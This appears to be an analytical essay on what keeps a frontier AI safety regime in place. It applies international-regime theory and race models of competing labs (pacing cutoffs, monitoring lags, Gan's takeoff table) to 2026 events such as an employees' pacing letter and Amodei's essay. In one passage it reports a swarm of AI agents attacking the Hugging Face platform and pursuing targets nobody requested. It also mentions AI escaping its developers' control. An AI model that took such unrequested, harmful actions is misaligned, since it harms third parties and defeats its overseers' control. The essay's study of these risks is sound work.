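# What sustains a frontier AI safety regime: the roles of labs, regulators and compute suppliers

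## What a frontier AI safety regime is and who keeps it in place

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems of the day, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies build them. A frontier AI safety regime is the set of norms, rules and checks that leads those companies to make sacrifices for safety, such as spending weeks testing a model for dangerous abilities or holding back one that fails. Parts of such a regime exist. Several companies have published safety policies, the European Union has its AI Act, and six American technology firms signed the voluntary White House Accord in September 2026. It is much less clear whether these parts will last once they require large sacrifices. Political scientists have studied the same question since the 1970s for trade, money, whaling and nuclear arms, and most of the useful vocabulary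 comes from their work.

### What counts as a regime

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition of a regime in international relations: "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge" in a given area.

All four terms have counterparts in frontier AI. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct, such as the belief that a capable enough model could help an amateur build a biological weapon and that its maker ought to prevent this. Norms are standards of behaviour in the form of rights and obligations, such as the obligation to test a new model for dangerous abilities before selling access to it. Rules are specific commands and prohibitions. For example, the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a large-scale risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and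 puts extra duties on its maker. Decision-making procedures are the accepted ways of making and carrying out collective choices. For example, independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models over several rounds, taking comments from companies, academics and campaigners.

In Krasner's account, principles and norms define a regime, while rules and procedures can change without ending it. The regime would survive if the EU raised its threshold tenfold. It would end if labs and governments stopped believing that developers have a duty to others to test their models, even if the laws requiring tests were never repealed. A regime can also weaken when practice drifts away from the rules. Krasner's example is the protection of diplomats. Spies who pose as diplomats weaken that regime, but they do so secretly and leave the norm unchallenged. The groups that seized American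 diplomats with the Iranian government's approval openly rejected the norm. A lab that quietly cuts its testing short is like the spies, while one that declares its testing to be nobody else's business is closer to the Iranian case and does more damage.

Krasner, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, did not count behaviour as part of a regime if it rests only on short-term calculation, such as the limits that the two sides observed in the Korean War for as long as it suited them. By that standard, a lab that postpones a launch because a safety test went badly, while a rival goes ahead, may well be following a regime, but a lab that postpones because the product is unfinished is not.

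Krasner defined regimes with states in mind. Strange complained in *Cave! Hic Dragones* that regime theory was imprecise, too static and too centred on the state. The last complaint has some force here, because companies make most of the important decisions in frontier AI. But Krasner's definition fits companies fairly well, since they have expectations of one another just as governments do. The important difference is that companies, unlike states, have a government above them.

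### Compute and the four groups of actors

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these parameters by passing text through the model, measuring how far its prediction of the next fragment of text (a "token") is from the real one, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error, over trillions of tokens. Running the model uses the parameters, unchanged, to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training and running both need compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity.

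The unit for measuring a training run is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token: two to make the guess and four to work out the correction. Take a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active at every step, and 15 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need almost 3,000 years for this training run, while 16,000 such chips working together need about 65 days. A run of this size therefore requires a building, a power supply and a large order of chips. Running the trained model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of an answer), or 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP, but a popular service produces an enormous number of tokens.

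Frontier labs are the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known American-owned labs, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A lab decides what to train, how long to test it and when to release it, and it knows more about its own models than anyone outside. It also directly loses time and sales when it is cautious. Some labs publish the parameters of their models, which makes the models "open-weight". Anyone with enough hardware can then run them, and the lab cannot withdraw them.

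Regulators can make a norm legally binding and punish those who ignore it. The European Commission's AI Office does this for general-purpose models under the AI Act. In the United States, California and New York have passed their own laws, while the federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. The US Commerce Department has a different regulatory role, licensing exports of advanced chips. No international body has comparable authority over labs or the states that host them.

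Compute suppliers make AI chips, make the equipment and parts for them, or rent out computing power. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest features. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out data centres full of AI chips. These firms are rarely mentioned in discussions of safety norms, and most have never promised to slow anything down. They matter because even a lab that ignores safety rules cannot train models without chips. Google is hard to classify because it trains frontier models, designs its own chips and rents computing power to other labs, including competitors.

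External evaluators test a lab's models or check its safety processes. METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking. These evaluators usually cannot stop a release, and they depend on the lab's consent for much of what they see. They provide information that the lab's rivals and regulators would otherwise lack.

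### Three explanations of why regimes last

Scholars give three main reasons why actors with no common ruler would follow shared rules: their interests, the power of a dominant state, and shared knowledge.

The case from interests owes most to Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984). Keohane distinguished harmony, in which each party's selfish policies happen to serve the others and nobody needs rules, from cooperation, in which the parties adjust policies that would otherwise conflict. He asked why governments comply with a rule even when it runs against their "myopic self-interest", meaning their interest on that issue alone. One reason he gives is that a regime links issues. A government whose nut-and-bolt makers demand import quotas may refuse them because it wants foreign markets to stay open to its semiconductors. Another is reputation, since a government that breaks its word will find the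 next agreement harder to get.

The rest of the answer concerns information, and Keohane borrowed it from the economics of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a low price for both. Owners of good cars then keep them, and sales that would have suited both sides never happen. Governments that cannot judge one another's sincerity miss good agreements in the same way, and regimes help by setting standards and letting members see who meets them. AI labs face much the same problem, since a lab might be willing to hold back a risky model if its rivals did likewise, but it cannot check whether they do.

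Keohane also argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Because building one is slow and difficult, members will put up with a flawed regime when the realistic alternative is nothing. His evidence is the trade and monetary regimes that the United States sponsored after 1945. Both weakened as American dominance eroded in the 1970s, yet up to the early 1980s the volume of industrialised countries' exports fell only in the severe recessions of 1975 and 1982–83. But retaliation also harms whoever carries it out, and members of the postwar trade agreement had used its formal provisions for retaliation only once, without effect. Regimes therefore depend mostly on reputation, which, as Keohane noted, restrains an actor only if others can observe the breach and still respond effectively. This limit matters a good deal for AI because much of what happens inside a lab is hidden from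 outsiders.

The explanation from power, often called hegemonic stability theory, holds that regimes need a dominant state. Krasner distinguished two versions. In one, the dominant state pays for things that everyone needs, such as emergency lending in a financial crisis. The economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the depression of the 1930s on the lack of such a leader, because the United States was unwilling to take on a role it could have filled and Britain wanted to lead but lacked the means. In the other version, the dominant state rewards and threatens weaker states until compliance becomes their best option. The distinction matters once the leader declines. The political scientist Arthur Stein argued that if the leader had been paying, others may start contributing when they see that they can no longer rely on it. Compliance that depended on rewards and threats ends when the leader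 can no longer use them on weaker states. A government that makes access to chips conditional on good behaviour is using this second kind of power.

Strange took the argument from power furthest. In a passage that Krasner quoted, she held that a shift in bargaining power or perceived national interest easily upsets any arrangement called a regime. Keohane's record of the 1970s counts against the strong form of this claim, since the institutions outlived the US dominance that had created them. But it does not refute the claim, because Keohane himself wrote of a lag and of inertia, and the United States still led in those years, though more weakly.

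The third explanation is shared knowledge. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on expertise and international policy, Haas (1992) defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in an area who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy aim. These communities gain influence because officials who do not understand a technical problem cannot work out where their country's interest lies, so they ask the experts. Experts who win posts in ministries and international secretariats can make their view of the problem last. Haas pointed to such communities in the protection of the ozone layer, the management of whaling and the control of nuclear arms. He added that this kind of cooperation may persist after the power that once compelled it has declined.

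Krasner's collection offers an older example in national quarantine rules, which followed political convenience until scientists found the microbe that causes cholera and learned that mosquitoes carry yellow fever. After that, states largely followed the science. But anyone with a microscope could see the microbe, and few could profit from denying it. Krasner wrote that when only some parties hold a belief, its weight depends on how powerful they are. Haas reported a similar limit from a study of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, in which experts could agree only on matters that were not politically contested. Frontier AI is far more contested than that. Its experts are also unusual because many of them work for the companies whose conduct is in question. Research on epistemic communities is of limited help with this because most of it has looked narrowly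 at groups of scientists, as Cross (2013) observed in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*.

### Ideas, institutions and material capabilities

Cox (1981), in *Social Forces, States and World Orders*, offered a way to treat the causes in these three seemingly rival explanations as parts of one structure. He described any historical order as a structure of three forces, ideas, institutions and material capabilities, which all influence one another. Sinclair (2016), in *Robert W. Cox's Method of Historical Structures Redux*, explains these terms. Ideas include both notions that nearly everyone shares, such as diplomatic immunity, and the competing views of a good order that different groups hold. Institutions stabilise an order, though rival groups may also fight over them. Material capabilities are technologies, physical plant and natural resources.

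In frontier AI, the ideas are beliefs about how dangerous the technology is and what its makers owe to everyone else. The institutions are safety policies, evaluators, laws and accords, and the material capabilities are above all compute. Cox refused to rank the three in advance; which of them drives the others has to be studied in each order. An order is most secure when all three fit together, and Cox reserved the word "hegemony" for that fit rather than for the strength of one state alone.

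The triangle lets us ask specifically whether a safety regime can last when ideas and institutions favour safety but nobody who favours it controls the chips. A follower of Strange would say no. Keohane and Haas give reasons to think that it might, at least for a time. The triangle does not settle the matter. Sinclair points out that it shows the structure clearly but not "how things move and why". To explain that, we have to go back to interests, power and knowledge, and to the record.

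### What stability means

Almost any arrangement looks stable while it demands little of its members, so "stable" needs a definition too. A regime is stable if the actors that matter join it, they comply even when they have to give something up, and it survives shocks such as a new competitor or a change of government.

A count of signatures is a poor test of membership because it ignores which labs have signed. Keohane noted that the states most eager to share research are often weak ones, with much to gain and little to contribute, and that the sharing fails without the strong ones. A pact among labs that trail the leader would have the same defect. Compliance is informative only when it requires a lab to give something up, and a lab that promises to halt at a level of danger its models have not reached has not yet done so. The test of shocks can mislead if regimes decay with a lag, because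 an arrangement that is still standing a year after losing its main support may be stable or may only be slow to collapse.

The answers may also differ between labs and countries. Labs in one country share a government that can, if it chooses, fine labs that cheat and protect those that comply. Allied countries have no such authority over them, but they deal with one another on trade, defence and much else, and Keohane's argument relies on linked issues of this kind.

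Conditions for a regime are harder between the United States and China. Krasner held that regimes cannot matter in a contest where each side cares only about its lead over the other, and he noted that few exist in security affairs. Jervis, in the same collection, thought that security regimes form only when states accept the status quo, war is costly, the issue spills over into others, and each great power believes that the others value mutual security as it does. War between the United States and China would certainly be costly, but it is far from obvious that either government accepts the present distribution of AI capability as a status quo worth keeping.

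## Why laboratories race and when mutual restraint can last

A lab that holds a model back for safety bears the commercial loss alone, but shares the benefit of a lower risk of disaster with its rivals and everyone else. A lab that considers only its own profits will therefore slow down less than the labs would if they decided together. This can happen even if nobody at the lab is reckless and everyone there believes in the danger.

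At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange and distinguishes two situations it might describe. If the danger is small compared with the profit from a better model, a lab does best to carry on whatever its rivals do, and it will break any agreement it can break without being penalised. If the danger is large, a lab wants to stop as long as its rivals stop too, and it mainly needs assurance that they will. A regime therefore depends most on penalties in the first situation and on good information in the second.

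### The early race models

The first formal statement of the problem came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

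Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing another team win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = μ / (e × n),

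or at full safety if that number is above 1. With μ = 1 and the highest enmity, two teams settle at s = 0.5 and five teams at s = 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

In this model, two teams face a higher risk when they know each other's capabilities (two thirds instead of a half), because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. This result depends on each team choosing its level of safety once, without seeing what the others chose, so no team can offer caution in return for caution. The model explains why labs might race, but it doesn't include agreements that might stop them.

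In a later model by Tan (2025), summarised in Kapelko's *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), two firms watch the value of AI rise and decide when to launch. A misaligned system would harm the leader and the follower equally, so the loss cancels out when a firm compares leading with following. The value at which firms rush to launch therefore does not depend on the size of the loss. If the loss is large enough, they launch even though the expected value of launching is negative. They do this because each firm expects the other to launch if it does not, so its own restraint would not prevent the harm.

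### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Unlike the teams in *Racing to the precipice*, the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can watch each other and change speed at any moment.

Each of two firms chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm at full speed gains one unit a year. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm rises above it, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard continues during a pause until the threshold catches up, because the dangerous model still exists.

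Each firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's. If both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profit therefore grows by α − β a year. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Take two firms that start level, exactly at the threshold, and let the hazard above the threshold be a constant λ. If both pace, they move at speed g, face no hazard, and see their profits grow at g(α − β). For each unit of current profit, the future is worth

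1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate:

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth more when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together. If safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.10 a year, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.10, or 5% a year.

Below the cutoff, no agreement to pace indefinitely can last. A firm at full speed cannot fall behind, so whatever its rival does, racing gives it at least what it would get if both raced, and it has no reason to accept less. On these numbers, two firms that face a hazard of 4% a year will race, although that amounts to about a one in three chance of disaster within a decade. Racing is rational for them because they count only their own lost profits. Firms that also counted the harm to everyone else would start pacing at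 a lower hazard.

### Why racing can continue above the cutoff

Fudenberg and Koh show that firms might not pace even when both would gain from it, because the cutoff for pacing is higher, at (1 − g)α.

Suppose a firm sits exactly at the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. If the leader slows down briefly, it avoids the hazard for that time but permanently gives up some capability, which reduces its profits at the rate (1 − g)α. It recovers none of this, because the rival does not slow down. When two firms slow down together, each recovers β because its competitor is weaker too, so the joint cutoff is lower than the cutoff for a firm acting alone. A firm level with a racing rival has even less reason to slow down, because the rival would cross the threshold anyway and the hazard would be the same.

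Let α be 0.30 and β 0.20, which keeps α − β at 0.10. The lower cutoff is still 5% a year and the higher one is 15%. A pair of plans is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing its plan while the other's stays the same. Below 5%, of the two plans, only racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not. From 5% to 15%, both are equilibria. Above 15%, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in all circumstances is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing. If the hazard grows as capability pulls further ahead of safety, the same three regions appear when λ is replaced by the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

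The middle region is the most interesting for a regime. At a hazard of 8% and a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth 10 times current annual profit to each firm, while racing is worth only 7.7 times. Yet each firm is still right to race if it expects the other to. Even a small incentive can be enough to keep a firm racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a leader races from the start because slowing down until its rival catches up would earn it about 1.5% less.

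In Krasner's terms, the firms' expectations can converge on either outcome, even though the profits and the danger are the same in both. A public commitment or a government forum could in principle move the firms from one outcome to the other without changing any payoff.

Retaliation also works better here than one would expect from Keohane's trade record. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can keep pacing if each plans to race forever once the other departs from the pace. The threat is credible as long as the hazard stays below the higher cutoff, because racing is then the best reply to a racer. That incentive makes a race possible, but it also helps sustain the agreement, since firms would usually doubt a threat that also hurts whoever carries it out.

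Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that move with the threshold give up less. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall to 2% and 6%. Delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because firms that have raced far beyond the threshold must wait for safety to catch up and stay exposed to the hazard while they wait. At a hazard of 8% a year, two level firms would wait up to about 2.3 years. If catching up would take longer, they do better to keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

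### Hidden progress and distrust

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees exactly how capable its rival is, but in practice labs develop and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between development and deployment, and a firm learns of its rival's progress only at deployment. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

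When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the lag makes no difference because pacing was already impossible. At or above the higher cutoff, pacing survives any lag. Between the two, it survives only if the lag is short enough, and the longest tolerable lag shrinks quickly as the hazard approaches the lower cutoff. In the example, firms can tolerate about three years of secrecy at a hazard of 8%, one year at 6% and six months at 5.5%. The profit rates behind these figures are invented, so only the pattern matters. Firms that barely prefer pacing need much better information to sustain an agreement than firms that are badly frightened.

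Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an evaluator who works inside the lab. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information raises the danger, because the two models deal with different uses of information. A team that must choose once can use knowledge of its rivals only to decide how much to skimp on safety, while firms that interact repeatedly can also use it to respond to a breach. A weakness of the lag model is that it counts risk only from deployment. An AI system can do harm while its developer is still using it internally, so a firm that hides such a system imposes a hazard that the lag model omits.

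However, better monitoring does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that cannot restart once they stop, learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay, and suspect that the rival may be a type that never stops. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain eventually. In the case that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, firms that trust each other little always race to disaster, while firms with a middling level of trust may either stop at once or race. At that middling level, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm loses little by continuing until it sees its rival stop, so each firm wants to stop second. Early stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

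We can't tell from either model which region the real labs are in, because nobody has measured α, β or the hazard. Both models also include only two firms, which are identical except perhaps for a head start. A third lab that joined neither the pacing nor the punishment would seriously weaken the threat that holds the agreement together. In the September model, safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, whereas real labs employ many safety researchers and could hire more during a slowdown. Leaving this out probably makes pacing look harder than it is.

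### Three labs competing for a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI labs. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. Three identical labs each choose a fixed share of their compute for research into stronger models, put 5% into safety research and use the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each dangerous level of capability.

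A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is none, each lab keeps a basic value and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins with a probability of 55% instead of one third.

Gan then asks how large a cut in cumulative hazard would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. Labs under a common rule that binds them all would accept a month for a cut of 0.25 points, which just makes up for receiving their profits later. A lab that decides alone counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds, so it demands three times as much, 0.75 points. The prize adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3. These demands lead to very different speeds:

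| Arrangement in Gan's model | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize remains, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, but each lab counts a third of its hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
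| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The race is 51 months shorter than the common rule and raises the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of that increase attributed to the contest for the prize depends on whether Gan removes the contest before or after making each lab count all of its own hazard. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which eliminates 91% of the increase. Removing it second eliminates only 39%. The average is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts a third of its hazard behaves as if every private gain from speed, including better odds of the prize, were three times as large.

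If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the danger when Gan removes it first and 20% when Gan removes it second, an average of 44%. The labs' neglect of the hazard they impose on one another is then the larger cause on average. It would be wrong to quote the 91% alone as the share of the danger that competition causes.

The number of labs also affects the risk. With two labs, the takeoff lasts about 28 months and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With four, each lab puts every chip it does not need for safety into research, and the probability rises to 81%. A new entrant therefore threatens restraint even if it is no more reckless than the others.

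### Lone restraint, audits and open publication

If one of the three labs alone adopts the common rule's very slow pace, its own contribution to the hazard almost disappears, but the other two labs accounted for two thirds of the danger. With one fewer serious competitor, they slow down a little, from 50% to 35% of compute. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction the same pace would achieve if it bound everyone. Milder restraint by one lab also achieves only 28% to 30% of the effect of a matching common rule. Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each lab would still gain by exceeding the common pace.

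Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which commits its signatories to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because audits don't change the value of a month's lead. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. But if every lab raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, each would also put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would bring it to 4%. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability to 63% if labs kept their pace, but they speed up, and it ends at 66%.

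This seems right as a warning about incentives but less convincing as a forecast of what the Accord will do. As Gan acknowledges, the model does not cover the monitoring itself, so it leaves out an auditor who finds a dangerous AI system in time. It also leaves out the use of audits that Fudenberg and Koh had in mind, which is to show rivals that a lab is keeping to an agreed pace. The Accord currently does little to show this, because it sets no pace to check and does not require labs to publish audit findings.

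In Gan's model, if all three labs published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move all three forward together, so it would raise the hazard and bring forward the profits in the same proportion. Each lab would then weigh hazard against profit as the industry as a whole does, and would slow to the pace of the common rule even if no such rule existed.

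Labs fall far short of this ideal because they publish late and keep much of their work private, and either habit restores some of the competition. Foreign rivals can also read what is published. Gan models only the danger of an AI escaping its developers' control and omits the harm that criminals or hostile governments might do with published methods. That omission seems particularly serious for a proposal to publish everything.

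### How much the numbers can bear

Gan presents the figures as an illustration. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50% research share is an assumption. Gan sets the value of a head start so that racing labs choose exactly this share. Neglected hazard and impatience explain only a small part of such a race, so the prize has to explain the rest. Its large role therefore partly reflects how Gan fitted the model.

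The assumed research share is not absurd. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes safety work and the lab's internal use, so capability research must take less. Raising the assumed share to 75% only increases the probability of catastrophe under racing from 75% to 79%.

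The level of danger matters far more. If the probability of disaster at full speed is below about 12%, labs won't settle at 50% whatever the prize is worth, because impatience and neglected hazard alone push them past it. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not conditional on a takeoff at full speed, so the model should use a higher number, but anyone who accepts them has little reason to trust the model's split between the two causes.

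A more basic assumption is that delay makes the world safer. In Gan's calibration, half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute and continues at the same rate however weak the available models are. This is why labs under the common rule can almost stop capability research and still benefit from the delay. Many safety problems may be hard to study until the models that have them exist, in which case researchers would learn much less from years of waiting. If they learned nothing, waiting would only prolong the exposure to danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down at all.

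Gan's labs also choose one research share for the whole period and cannot react to one another. The finding that a voluntary pledge collapses depends heavily on this assumption. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch and respond to one another, and they sometimes keep to a pace without an outside authority because each knows the others will respond if it cheats. Real labs are probably somewhere between the two, since they see each other's releases but learn about internal work late and only in part. Gan's model also leaves out what labs earn from customers along the way, and both models leave out governments, chip suppliers and losses to anyone except the firms.

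*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers partial evidence of how people behave in such races. The researchers matched people in pairs and statistically analysed the decisions of 338 participants. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or drawing the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

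The researchers preregistered the prediction that a higher maximum risk would make people safer. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were ahead also tended to be more careful, though this effect was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both patterns came from exploratory work after the original predictions had failed, so they need to be replicated.

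The experimental results fit the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model well, where a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. They fit less well with the idea that knowing the danger has increased is enough to bring restraint. But the players risked only their own winnings, while the central feature of the AI race is a hazard to everyone. Companies with boards, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake may also consider the odds more carefully than volunteers in a game.

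Fudenberg and Koh and Gan all assume that every lab knows the true hazard, but real labs do not. In the example with a cutoff of 5% a year, a lab that estimates the hazard at 8% wants an agreement to pace, while a lab that estimates it at 4% wants to race whatever the others do. Monitoring can show the second lab that its rivals have slowed down, but this gives it no reason to do the same.

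## How shared beliefs about danger form, spread and lose force

A lab's estimate of the hazard and its expectations of its rivals depend partly on how beliefs about danger spread from a few specialists to lab leaders.

### How a warning becomes a norm

A shared belief about danger usually begins with specialists who agree that something is dangerous and roughly why. Few outsiders act on that agreement until an accident or a demonstration lets them see the danger, as the microscope did with cholera. Once the belief is common, those who could cause the harm begin to expect precautions from one another, and each knows the others expect the same of it. A norm has taken hold when those who break it feel the need to give an excuse, because in doing so they concede that the rule applies. For example, a company that explains that it skipped some tests because a model was only a minor update has accepted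 that it ought to test its models.

Specialists in frontier AI agreed early, in general terms, that labs should test for dangerous capabilities and pause if they find them. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for labs to stop together when one of them finds a dangerous capability, cites a pre-2025 survey of 51 experts. In it, 98% agreed at least somewhat that labs building artificial general intelligence should "run evaluations to assess their models' dangerous capabilities", and 93% thought that labs should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The sample is small, and the experts could still have disagreed widely about what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous. Some might pause over a model that writes good malware, and others only over one that escapes its developers.

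Governments have also tried to supply a common scientific account. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in a second edition in February 2026, reviews the evidence on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. It can give officials in different countries the same facts to argue from, but it recommends no policies, so it leaves open how long a lab should hold back a model.

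The public evidence came later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Amodei compared studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but thought current models could teach researchers a great deal.

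Two things changed Amodei's mind in 2026. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors and so speed up their own development. The other was the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wanted every frontier lab to behave as if the incident had happened to it. People usually try to build a norm this way, by presenting one company's failure as a reason for all companies to take precautions.

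### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown.

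The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day later and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. Willison, a software developer and blogger, later reported 1,324. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The signers were a small share of the labs' staff, and senior people were over-represented.

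Whose names are on a public list probably matters more to the growth of a norm than the number of names. A chief scientist who privately worries about the pace of development cannot easily find out whether a counterpart at a rival lab worries too. If both are on the list, each learns that the other worries, and each knows that the other knows. This knowledge could change what a lab does in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where a lab wants to pace only if its rivals will.

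But signing required little sacrifice, because the letter asked the government to build something and bound no lab to anything. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among the labs that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that none of them could risk one alone, a view a lab can hold indefinitely without slowing down.

The signers also wanted less restraint than the word "pacing" may suggest. Mowshowitz observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most of them want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to. They object to the far greater speed that might follow once AI automates its own research. This helps explain how people at four competing companies could sign the same text, but they could still easily disagree later about when AI has reached that dangerous speed.

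### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei asked for more in his essay of 12 September. He proposed pacing, meaning that labs would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give independent evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thought that parts of the second would require the government to waive antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

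The heads of three rival labs replied favourably within two days, though Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) noted that the four lab heads each wanted something different. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. A day later he added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitments for the company.

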